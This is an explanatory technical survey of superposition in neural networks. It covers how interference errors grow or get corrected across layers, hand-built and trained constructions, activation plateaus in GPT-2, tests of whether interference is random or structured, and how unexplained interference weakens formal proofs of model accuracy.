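In superposition, a layer can enlarge the errors it receives, while the formulas ε√L and εL assume that it doesn't. For example, suppose a model has 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with 10 active at value 1 and new random directions at every layer. Interference gives each readout an error of about √(10/1,000) = 0.1. If the layer writes all 10,000 readouts back without a threshold, the next layer receives 10,000 small errors, each multiplied by an overlap of about 1/√1,000. They add up to 0.1 × √(10,000/1,000),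 or about 0.32. One layer later, the error is about 1, as large as the signal.

The error grows by a factor of √(d/m) per layer, and therefore exponentially with depth, even though every term is independent. Nearly all of it comes from inactive features, whose errors are small but very numerous.

A threshold at ½ stops interference from building up by setting inactive features to exactly 0. Errors with a typical size of 0.1 exceed ½ about once in 3.5 million readouts, so we should expect about 0.3 false features in total over 100 layers.

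With 20 active features instead of 10, as in the earlier example of random directions, about two inactive features cross the threshold in the first layer. The layer writes them at full strength, so about 22 features interfere in the next one. If each layer adds the average number of errors, there are about 2 false features after one layer, 6 after two, 15 after three, 50 after four and more than 350 after five. Protection that was almost perfect with 10 active features therefore fails within a few layers with 20. The Hopfield network in the previous section breaks down abruptly because its errors also create more crosstalk.

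This example makes interference easier to remove than it would be in a network that stays in superposition. It applies a separate threshold to each of 10,000 features, but a layer with 1,000 neurons has only 1,000 nonlinearities, so such a network has to use the same neurons to remove interference from many features.

### Random codes that compute and correct

A network performs *computation in superposition* when it computes more nonlinear functions of its features than it has neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed such a network to compute the AND of every pair of features. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the AND of a pair is 1 only when both features are 1.

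Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it turns on when at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of features i and j, one averages the neurons connected to both. Errors arise when other active features turn on some of those neurons. For example, if i is active and j isn't, a neuron connected to both still turns on if it also connects to another active feature. Only a small share of the neurons have such a connection, and that share shrinks roughly as 1/√m as the layer gets wider.

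One layer of this kind works for any fixed number of active features k. Stacking such layers directly could make the error grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues put a correction layer after each one. The correction layer assigns every feature a random set of neurons, with a random sign for each connection. Each neuron adds up its features' readouts, using those signs. If the readouts were perfect, the sum would be a whole number, usually 0. A staircase function built from ReLUs then rounds the sum. The function is flat within ⅓ of each whole number from −2 to 2, so it removes errors smaller than ⅓.

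The interference enters just before the rounding. If a neuron connects to n features whose readouts have errors of size ε, the random signs make the total error about ε√n instead of εn. For fixed k and ignoring logarithms, n is proportional to d/√m and ε to 1/√m, so the total error is proportional to √d/m^(3/4). This stays small only while d is below about m^(3/2), which determines how many features the deep construction can handle.

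These results concern very large networks. With 10,000 features, 1,000 neurons and 10 active features, each neuron in the correction layer would connect to about 100 features. Readout errors of 0.1 would add up to about 1, which is three times the rounding margin. Shi and colleagues also point out that the argument for deep networks is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. The argument allows failures on a negligible fraction of inputs.

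Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prevent interference from building up by making each step exact. Their network computes a chosen list of ANDs, then applies a threshold at ½ to recover every output without error before encoding them again. The basic version assumes at most two active features. Allowing up to k active features makes the network larger by a factor that grows exponentially with k.

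They also proved that an architecture that can be set to compute any ordered list of d′ ANDs needs at least on the order of d′ log d′ parameters, because the parameters have to specify which list it computes. With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, the width must be at least of order √(d′ log d′). So although a layer can store exponentially many features in m dimensions, the number it can compute in this flexible way grows only about as fast as m². Shi and colleagues stress that the limit applies to the whole family of tasks, and that a particular function may need far fewer neurons.

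### Many small circuits in one network

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea from logic gates to whole networks. They wanted to fit many small networks, or circuits, into a large one that can run a few of them at a time. Their calculation of the noise in a single layer was correct, but a commenter on the post found that the noise grew too much from one layer to the next.

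*Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected the construction. The corrected version puts T circuits, each with c neurons per layer, into a network with m neurons per layer, and at most k circuits are active on any input. Each circuit neuron has copies on S neurons of the large network, and the readout averages the copies. The placement ensures that neurons from two different circuits share at most one network neuron, so one circuit can contribute at most 1/S of its signal to another's readout.

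Active circuits leak into inactive ones through the shared neurons, with a typical error of √(kc/m). In the next layer this error can leak back into the active circuits. If nothing suppressed it, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Tc/m) per layer, the same kind of amplification as in the example with 10,000 features.

The construction suppresses most of it by assuming that an inactive circuit's neurons stay at 0 when their inputs contain a little noise. Any network neuron that serves only inactive circuits then stays off and blocks the error. Neurons that serve an active circuit have to let its signal through, and they let noise through as well. The error on inactive circuits therefore doesn't accumulate, while the error on active ones at layer l is about

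√((l − 1) k T c²/m²).

This is the square-root growth of independent errors. To make the errors independent, Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, and they randomly reassign circuits to network neurons at every layer. If the same circuits kept sharing neurons, the errors would be correlated and much larger. They noticed this problem only when they wrote code for the construction.

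For example, if a network of width 10,000 holds 25,000 circuits of width 4, with five active at a time, the circuits have ten times as many neurons as the network. Ignoring constant factors, each layer adds an error of about 0.14 to the active circuits, and the total error reaches about 0.7 by layer 26. It would reach 3.5 if the errors were fully aligned.

These numbers are at the limit of what a hand-coded test supports. *Rotations in Superposition* found that the corrected construction worked on circuits that rotate two-dimensional inputs when T(c/m)² was below 0.004. Under that condition, the circuits can together have more neurons than the network only if the network is over 250 times as wide as one circuit. The networks that fit on the laptop used for the tests left little room for superposition.

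| Construction | Active at once | Approximate capacity at width m, ignoring logarithms | What happens to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | k features at every step | m^(3/2)/k³ features | Rounding removes them after each step |
| Adler and Shavit | 2 features | m² outputs | Exact thresholds leave none |
| Linsefors and Bushnaq | k circuits of width c | m²/(k²c²) circuits | They grow as √L in active circuits |

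Some errors depend on each other even when feature directions are random. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) analyzes a single layer that computes ANDs of features with random directions. Every AND that involves a given feature uses that feature's readout, so one unusually large interference term can make many of them wrong together. As a result, most draws of the directions and inputs may produce no errors, while a few produce a great many.

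This affects how many dimensions the layer needs. When k is very small compared with d, keeping the average number of errors near zero takes twice as many dimensions as making an error-free result likely. The difference is smaller at moderate sizes. For 10,000 features, 20 of them active, and a threshold halfway between the correct answers, Li and colleagues' leading-order formulas give about 3,900 dimensions for the first goal and 3,600 for the second. They don't study deeper networks, but a burst of errors is harder for a later layer to correct than the same number spread over many inputs.

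### What does training find?

The constructions show that a network could tolerate random-like interference over many layers, but they don't show that training produces anything similar. Finding computed features in a trained network isn't enough to show this either. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND, so a probe could detect an AND that the network never uses.

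An early trained example of apparent computation in superposition depended on a flaw in the task. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs. Computing 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignoring the others gives an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all inputs alike, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's method might differ from computation in superposition.

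Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to interference in the task itself. The network stores its inputs along 100 fixed random directions, and a copy of the inputs bypasses the neurons and goes straight to the output. Because the directions overlap slightly, each input in the copy is mixed with a little of every other input. To produce the target output, the neurons have to compute ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M cancels this interference.

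When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with the leakage also lost its advantage when they continued training without it. Increasing the size of M lowered the loss up to a point, and the neurons' weights lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M. The network was using a fixed linear pattern in the interference. The full mechanism remains unknown, and Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single runs.

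A different loss function gave a more convincing result. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the bypass and trained 50 neurons to compute just the 100 ReLUs. With squared error, the network again computed half of them and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the simple solution.

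Each feature had a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. A positive input excited the neurons in its code and slightly inhibited the others, which the ReLU then set to zero. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto the neurons in another feature's code, the largest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested.

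They also replaced the learned codes with their own, using only three adjustable numbers for the weights. Random codes of five neurons gave 1.9 times the trained network's loss. Codes that used every neuron equally and overlapped less gave 1.12 times the trained network's loss. Random codes therefore avoid most of the loss, but arranging the codes reduces it further.

This network has one hidden layer and clean inputs, so it receives no errors from an earlier layer. In a preliminary experiment, Linsefors trained one-layer networks and found that their circuits used many of the neurons. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer, the circuits used only small subsets of neurons, as the corrected construction predicts. She trained the networks with squared error, which she thinks is probably the wrong loss for encouraging superposition.

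### Plateaus in language models

If a language model corrects small errors, slightly perturbing its activations should hardly change its output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, tested this in GPT-2. They changed an activation vector in an early layer by increasing amounts and measured the effect on later activations and on the predicted probabilities of the next token. Small changes, within what they call an activation plateau, had little effect, and larger ones had much more.

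They also found that moving an activation toward one from another real input changed the output more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. This seemed to fit error correction, since a move toward another real activation should change actual features, while a random move should look more like noise. In a later note, Heimersheim said he had become less confident in this comparison. Lee and Heimersheim had developed a better baseline for the perturbation directions in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, and he thought the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference.

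In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of insensitivity in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. They found regions within which the model's output hardly changes, separated by boundaries where it changes sharply. The regions emerge during training and become more distinct as it continues, and they are also more distinct in larger models. Similar prompts tend to fall in the same region and lead to similar predictions.

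*Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle, 2025) describes a related pattern. When activations move gradually from those of one input to those of another, activations in later layers can stay almost the same for most of the way and then change suddenly.

### Error correction or saturation?

These results all fit error correction, but a model can produce a plateau without correcting anything. One possible cause is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In the attention layers of a language model, these weights determine how much information each position takes from the others. Shinkle points out that once a score is far below the rest, its weight is close to zero, and further changes to the score have almost no effect.

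With two scores that differ by 5, the larger one gets a weight of 0.993. Reducing the difference by 1 lowers that weight to 0.982. If the scores start out equal, changing the difference by 1 moves one weight from 0.5 to 0.73, about 20 times as much. This produces a flat region and a steep boundary without superposition. If the differences between scores grow during training, saturation could also explain why the regions become sharper.

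The choice of output measure also matters. One of Heimersheim and Mendel's measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. It is zero when they are identical and at first grows with the square of the difference between them. The curve therefore starts out flat even if the model responds in proportion to every small perturbation. Ordinary distance between late activations doesn't have this problem, so a plateau in that measure is stronger evidence.

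Normalization explains less of the plateau. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer's computation, which removes changes in overall length. But when a perturbation is perpendicular to the activation, the rescaled vector moves in proportion to the perturbation at first and then levels off. A plateau has the opposite shape, changing little at first and rapidly later.

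These simpler explanations fit the result from artificial activations least well. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations built from sparse autoencoder features didn't have plateaus like those around real activations. The shape of the Kullback–Leibler curve should be the same for both kinds of activation, so it can't explain the difference. Saturation might still explain it if the artificial activations lie closer to the boundaries between regions or produce less extreme attention scores.

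A flat output also doesn't show that the model removed the error, because later layers may ignore it. To test for correction directly, one could add interference-like errors to the activations and check whether the readouts of known features return to their original values over the next few layers.

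## Is the interference in trained networks random or structured?

Some of the interference in trained networks seems structured, and some looks random. Overlaps that follow correlations in the training data tend to recur when researchers retrain a network from a different random seed, while many others change. It is harder to tell whether the overlaps that change are random within a single network, because most experiments compare networks with each other.

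### Two definitions of interference weights

The case for randomness comes mainly from a note in which Olah and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, compared two copies of a toy network. They call interference weights noise in the sense that these weights increase the loss or at least don't reduce it. Such weights can still be predictable, as in the triangle from the first section, where every interference weight is −½.

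One definition of an interference weight is the difference between an effective weight and an *ideal weight*, which is roughly the connection the network would learn if every feature had its own dimension. The toy model has to reproduce its input, so its ideal weight is about 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features. Any overlap between two features is therefore interference.

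The other definition counts an effective weight as real if setting it to zero raises the loss, and as interference otherwise.

These definitions classify helpful interference differently. In an earlier example, two features shared one direction, each was active on 10 percent of inputs, and both were active together on 9 percent. The effective weight from feature 2 to the output for feature 1 is ½ and the ideal weight is 0, so the whole weight is interference by the first definition. But removing it raises the average squared error of that output from 0.005 to 0.025, so the weight is real by the loss-based definition. That definition classifies any useful weight as real, which rules out useful interference.

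Olah and colleagues also expect interference weights to disappear if every feature gets its own dimension and training continues, but they say this is a simplification. Learned features often mix several properties, which can make a few interference weights slightly useful. The enlarged network might also use its extra capacity to learn connections that the original lacked.

Neither definition is practical for a large model, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections and each one would have to be optimized or removed. The researchers therefore used a toy model to test ways of identifying real weights that take less compute, such as choosing the largest weights or those with the largest average effect. These shortcuts looked better when judged by how much of the loss benefit they captured than by how many real weights they found.

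### Comparing two seeds

In the two-seed experiment from the first section, where each feature was active on 2 percent of inputs, only the real weights agreed between the copies. The features were interchangeable, so nothing in the data determined which ones overlapped.

When features aren't interchangeable, the data can determine some of the structure. Olah and colleagues trained another toy model on two sets of 100 features. Each input activated two features from one set and none from the other. Overlaps between the sets varied more than overlaps within a set, and some were strongly negative, which causes no error when the two features never occur together. Knowing which set each feature belongs to therefore helps predict the size of its overlaps.

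The toy models were meant to reproduce patterns that Anthropic researchers had seen in a one-layer language model. The researchers had trained two copies of that model from different seeds and used sparse autoencoders to find features in each. They calculated each feature's *logit weights*, the amounts by which the feature raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. These weights should contain interference because the path from a feature to a token runs through layers in superposition.

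In both copies, a feature for Arabic script had large positive weights to tokens used in Arabic. Its weights to most other tokens were near zero and largely uncorrelated between the copies. This is better evidence of randomness than the toy result because tokens aren't interchangeable, so correlations in the text could have made the smaller weights agree. However, part of the disagreement may come from the autoencoders, since the researchers trained a separate one for each copy.

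Small weights aren't always interference. Another feature in the language model responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues built a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The model had to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix and v is a constant vector, rather than copy its input. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, but the researchers had trouble finding suitable settings. Under some settings, training from both seeds reached the same configuration, so even the interference was reproducible. They also couldn't find settings that kept the desired pattern when training ran to convergence. Because they chose the settings to match the language model, the resemblance is weak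 evidence that the language model's weights have the same cause.

### How much of the geometry recurs?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured agreement between seeds while varying the correlations in the data. Their network receives several numbers for each class and must choose the class with the largest total. It compresses the input into m dimensions, then computes a score for each class. The classes act as the features, and there are three times as many classes as dimensions.

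They trained ten networks in each condition and compared all 45 pairs of networks. For each network, they scaled the class directions to length one and listed the overlap between every pair of classes. The similarity of two networks is the correlation between their lists. Rotating a network's directions doesn't change this measure, but swapping two classes usually does.

| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated inputs | Paired inputs | Globally correlated inputs |
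|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In the paired condition, inputs for one class were active together with inputs for a partner class. The networks made partners perpendicular but arranged the other classes differently from seed to seed. In the global condition, the classes had a circular order and neighbors were often active together. This order gave every class a defined relation to every other, and the networks learned nearly the same geometry across seeds.

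If each network's overlaps consist of a pattern common to all seeds plus an independent remainder, the similarity is the common pattern's share of the variance. With 90 classes, that share is 80 percent in the global condition and 17 percent in the uncorrelated one. The remainder differs between seeds, but it could still follow some rule within each network.

The 17 percent is puzzling. With uncorrelated inputs the classes are interchangeable, so fully independent training runs should have an average similarity of zero. With 4,005 pairs among the ninety classes, chance alone would rarely give a similarity above about 0.05. The runs probably had something else in common, perhaps the same training sample.

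Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. Across four image datasets, the overlaps between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 from one seed to another. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to have similar directions.

Some of this agreement has little to do with a shortage of dimensions. For a dataset with ten classes, one version of the network had ten dimensions in its narrow layer, enough to make every class direction perpendicular to the others. The overlaps still had a correlation of 0.80 between seeds. The similar directions for cats and dogs may therefore reflect visual properties the two classes share, much as Denver and Boulder had similar vectors because they have similar coordinates.

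The pattern changed when the researchers started from a classifier already trained on millions of other images. Its accuracy on the ten classes was close to 100 percent. The class directions were about equally spaced, but their order differed from seed to seed. Ten equally spaced directions in two dimensions form a regular pattern, in which the number of steps between two classes determines their overlap. The overlaps would look random in a comparison between seeds, even though the order of the classes is enough to describe all 45 overlaps within one network.

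### Adversarial inputs

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. The same change often works on several networks. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. If so, these weights can matter for safety even when they do nothing useful on ordinary inputs.

Interference makes such changes possible because it lets many inputs that should be irrelevant to a decision slightly affect it. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and the effects stay small. But an adversary can combine these effects so that they all push toward the same wrong answer. This is the worst case from the section on random directions, except that here someone is searching for it.

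In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the changes found by a standard attack closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. The average cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Successful attacks carried over to a network trained from another seed 5 percent of the time with uncorrelated inputs, 33 percent with paired inputs and 98 percent with globally correlated inputs. The rate was higher when the networks' geometries were more similar, as one would expect. If two networks have the same directions up to a rotation, a change that makes interference add up in one will also do so in the other.

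Interference explains less about whether an image classifier can be fooled. When Stevinson and colleagues widened the narrow layer from two dimensions to ten, the average absolute overlap between class directions fell from about 0.6 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. In the narrow networks, overlaps did help predict how an attack would change the scores of other classes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

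### Does interference transfer between language models?

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for shared interference in language models. They used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features on two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Another language model described each feature from text that activated it. The researchers then selected pairs whose directions overlapped although their descriptions seemed unrelated.

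When the researchers added the direction of one feature in a pair to a small model's activations, the model's predictions shifted toward words associated with the other feature. The shift was larger when the two features overlapped more. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how similar the features' descriptions were, and it was larger than the effect of random features.

This result nearly follows from the definition of interference. Adding s times w_j to the activations changes the tied readout of feature i by s(w_i·w_j), whether the overlap between the two features is random or structured. The experiment shows that the rest of the model doesn't completely remove the interference, but not that the overlaps are structured.

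Only the transfer experiments can provide evidence for a pattern. The researchers collected words linked to interfering features in the small models and placed them before prompts given to larger models from the Llama and Gemma families. They measured how often words of a target type, such as places or numbers, rose into the model's top 30 predictions. The table gives three of the results.

| Model and target type | High-interference words | Low-interference words | Random words |
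|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, places | 28.2% | 23.1% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 9B, numbers | 29.9% | 30.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama 8B, time | 25.6% | 26.3% | 26.0% |

Across eight target types and three larger models, high-interference words outperformed random words by about 1.5 percentage points on average. They did better than random words in 20 of the 24 cases and better than low-interference words in 18. Gong and colleagues consider the transfer strong for only three of the eight types: places, numbers and science.

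The small models' results make the transfer harder to interpret. In Pythia-70M, high-interference words did slightly worse than random ones on average, and in GPT-2 Small they did 1.6 points better. If interference caused the gains in the larger models, we would expect a clearer effect in the small models, where the researchers found the interference. Words linked to the same features might instead affect all the models through ordinary associations in text.

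Direct changes to the larger models' activations succeeded much more often, more than 95 percent of the time for some target types. But the researchers tuned the strength of each change to get a large effect, so these rates alone don't show how much of the effect depends on shared interference.

They also examined 459,229 overlapping pairs that seemed to recur in both small models. Two language models judged whether the features in each pair were related after all, and at least one found a relation in 27.7 percent of cases. In a separate test with 3,800 comparisons, a language model chose the more related of two feature pairs. The descriptions within each pair were equally dissimilar, but only one pair had a high overlap. The model chose that pair 64.3 percent of the time, so large overlaps are associated with relations that the descriptions missed.

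Some of these relations are simple. For example, a feature for playing cards overlapped with a feature for economics paper authors, one of whom has the surname Card. Two models could easily learn the same overlap because the word "card" appears in both contexts.

The results from Gong and colleagues support the claim that some overlaps recur because models learn from similar text. Their summary slide states more broadly that superposition in large language models "is NOT random", but the results don't rule out that the rest of the interference, possibly most of it, is random-like.

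### Features that the measurement creates

The overlaps in these language models are between learned dictionary directions, which may differ from the directions the models use. In one layer of Pythia-70M, Gong and colleagues found that 14.5 percent of feature pairs had an overlap above 0.1. For random directions in the layer's 512 dimensions, the figure would be 1 or 2 percent. The learned directions are clearly not random, but the autoencoder could have introduced some of that structure.

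Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that this can happen even when the true features don't interfere at all. They trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from five perpendicular features, with two active on average. The autoencoder learned the correct directions when it could use two features per input, but mixed correlated features together when it could use only 1.8. The direction it learned for one feature then included a positive amount of any feature that often occurred with it and a negative amount of any that seldom did.

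A modest error in the dictionary can look like strong interference. If two features have perpendicular directions, but the learned direction for one includes 0.2 times the other's direction, the features appear to have an overlap of about 0.2. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have an overlap of 0.04.

Training favors this mistake because it lowers the error when the autoencoder can use too few features. In a larger test with 50 perpendicular features, 11 were active on average, but the autoencoder could use only five. The mixed directions it learned gave a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that most commonly used sparse autoencoders allow too few active features, so many published dictionaries may contain such errors.

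These errors could also be mistaken for transfer between models. They follow correlations between features, which will be similar in models trained on similar text. Two autoencoders could then make the same errors, so that the same interference seems to appear in both models. The same concern applies to broader comparisons such as *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), which measured how similar the spaces of learned features are in different models.

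Dictionaries also miss many features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah describes an autoencoder that found 13 million features in a Claude language model, including features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods. But the model also contained information about small coffee shops and street intersections there, which suggested to him that it had at least 100 times as many features in total. If so, the dictionary covers at most 1 percent of the features and 0.01 percent of the feature pairs. The missing features are mostly rare, and their overlaps may follow different patterns from those of common features.

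### Shuffling the overlaps

A permutation test would compare a trained network with shuffled copies of itself. It works best in a toy model, where researchers know the true features. They would calculate the table of overlaps between features, keep the diagonal fixed, and randomly reassign the other entries among the pairs. Shuffling preserves the distribution of overlaps but changes which pairs have which overlaps. If the loss is consistently higher after shuffling, the original assignment was helping the network.

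For example, four features can be stored in two dimensions as two perpendicular pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Of the six pairwise overlaps, two are −1 and four are 0. In this example, each feature equals 1 on 10 percent of inputs, and a ReLU follows the tied readouts. The table gives the average squared error, summed over the four features, for two kinds of data.

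| Data | Trained arrangement | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite features never occur together | 0 | 0.027 |
| All features are independent | 0.040 | 0.039 |

In the first row, the trained network puts both −1s on pairs that never occur together, so it makes no errors. Only one of the 15 possible arrangements does this, and the test detects this structure. In the second row, the original overlaps are just as regular, but shuffling them makes almost no difference, so the test detects only structure that affects the loss.

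The hand-built Persian rug from the section on packing is a larger example of structure that the test would miss. Its loss depends almost entirely on the total squared overlap in each readout, and with 8,192 features, shuffling would typically change those totals by only 1 or 2 percent. If shuffling did not increase the loss, that would support treating the overlaps as independent when estimating the average error on the same data. But the overlaps could still have a short description, and an adversary might still be able to exploit them.

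A related test would keep the directions fixed and randomly reassign the features to them, which preserves the geometry but breaks its connection to the data. An increase in loss would mean that the network had matched its overlaps to correlations or to other differences between features. If shuffling individual overlaps raised the loss but reassigning features did not, the benefit would come from the geometry itself, for example from spreading large overlaps evenly among the readouts.

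Reassigning features also avoids tables that no set of directions could produce. In the four-feature example, shuffling might give feature 1 an overlap of −1 with both feature 2 and feature 3. Features 2 and 3 would then have to point the same way, but the shuffled table could still list their overlap as 0.

Both tests need controls. The biases are fitted to the original overlaps, so a shuffle could raise the loss simply because they no longer fit. Researchers should therefore refit the biases after each shuffle. They should also swap only features of similar frequency and importance, since common features tend to have smaller overlaps than rare ones. Running the same procedure on random directions would show how much the loss changes when there is no arrangement to destroy.

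In a language model, the logit weights of a one-layer transformer would be a practical place to start, because features affect the token scores almost linearly. Researchers could shuffle a feature's interference weights among tokens of similar frequency and measure the change in prediction loss. They would have to leave the real weights in place, so the result would depend on how they distinguish real weights from interference. The loss-based definition would exclude every weight that helps on its own from the shuffle, which would favor the conclusion that the rest is noise. Using ideal weights avoids this circularity, but researchers would have to estimate them with a dictionary whose own errors can look like interference.

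## Why does unexplained interference weaken formal proofs?

A formal proof has to cover every way the unexplained interference terms could combine, including ways that never occur in practice. It therefore can't treat interference as random just because the interference passes tests like those in the previous section. If the signs of the terms are unknown, the proof has to add up their absolute values, as with the aligned errors in the section on layers.

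ARC gives an example from an image-recognition network, in which a curve-detecting neuron feeds into a later one. A proof about the later neuron based on this connection would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the first neuron's effect. Interpretability researchers usually assume no such neuron exists until somebody finds it, but a proof can't rely on that assumption.

### Proving that a small transformer is accurate

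In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much this caution weakens proofs. They trained 151 small transformers from different seeds to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

Each model has one attention layer with a single head. The head gives each number an attention score that rises with the number's size, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the resulting weights. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. A direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

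A proof in Gross and colleagues' study consists of a computation on the model's weights and a general argument that the result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. They measure the proof's length by how many operations the computation takes. They replace whatever the proof doesn't explain with the values that would hurt accuracy most, a method they call "pessimal ablation".

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
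|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 0.349 |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input, so it gives the exact accuracy without explaining anything. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter. It uses a property of attention to show that if the model is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more complicated inputs that combine them. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. The certified accuracy falls because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever the model fails on one of the related simple inputs, even if the model gets that input right.

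The sub-cubic proof considers only two numbers at a time, so it has to find the worst case for different parts of the model separately. For example, the direct path might do the most harm when the last number is 5, while attention is least reliable when the last number is 30. The proof adds these two worst cases together, even though no input can have both 5 and 30 as its last number.

The averaging step recovers some of this loss. Suppose one part of the model contributes +10 or −10, depending on one of the numbers, and another part always contributes the opposite. The true sum is zero, but the separate worst cases add up to −20. If the first part depends little on anything else, the proof can add its average for each value of that number to the second part, where the two cancel. Only the small deviations from the average then need a separate worst case. In the experiments, this step doubled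 the certified accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

### How small leftover terms produce large bounds

The attention scores come from a table with one row for each possible last number and one column for each number the model can attend to. This table is the product of four matrices. A single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, explains nearly all of it. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this pattern was about 500 times as strong as the next strongest.

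With the strongest patterns removed from the four matrices, the remainders looked like noise. Multiplying these remainders gives an error term for the scores. The largest difference between two entries in the same row matters because it could make the model attend to the wrong number.

The true largest difference is just under 1.85. The score rises by about 7 on average when a number increases by 1, so the error is too small to reverse the usual order of two neighboring numbers. But computing the true difference requires multiplying out the matrices, which a shorter proof has to avoid. The table shows the upper bounds guaranteed by several methods that are cruder or need less computation, and the last column divides each bound by 7.

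| Method | Largest difference | In steps between neighboring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything and inspect the entries | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some matrices, then bound the row differences | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Use the largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the row differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
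| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. For the four remainders, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30, but the actual product of the matrices stretches vectors by at most 7.6. The two figures would match only if each matrix's output pointed in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Nothing in the proof rules this out, so the bound must allow for it. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is quicker to compute but gives a bound larger than the whole range of scores.

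These differences affect the certified accuracy. Proofs that multiplied some of the matrices before bounding the error in the attention scores certified an accuracy of 0.675 on average, while proofs that handled the matrices one at a time certified 0.316. A crude singular-value bound on the direct path guaranteed correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, probably ones in which all four numbers are the same.

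The same type of proof tended to give better guarantees for models with less left unexplained. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise doesn't build up across a network. As an example, they cite the networks of Hänni and colleagues, which use random weights to correct errors.

The errors in these experiments are leftover weight terms, and nobody has shown that they come from superposition. The models represent 64 numbers in 32 dimensions, so the numbers' vectors can't all be perpendicular. But Gross and colleagues defined the leftovers by removing the strongest patterns from each matrix, without identifying features or measuring their overlaps. The experiments therefore show how small unexplained terms affect a proof, whatever their cause.

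### Feature interactions in a language model

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the same kind of proof to learned features. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a single set of features to reconstruct activations in several layers. The proof bounds the difference between the model's activations and this reconstruction, one layer at a time:

error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error.

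K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the error bound exceeds 100 after ten layers, even if the actual error stays close to 0.1.

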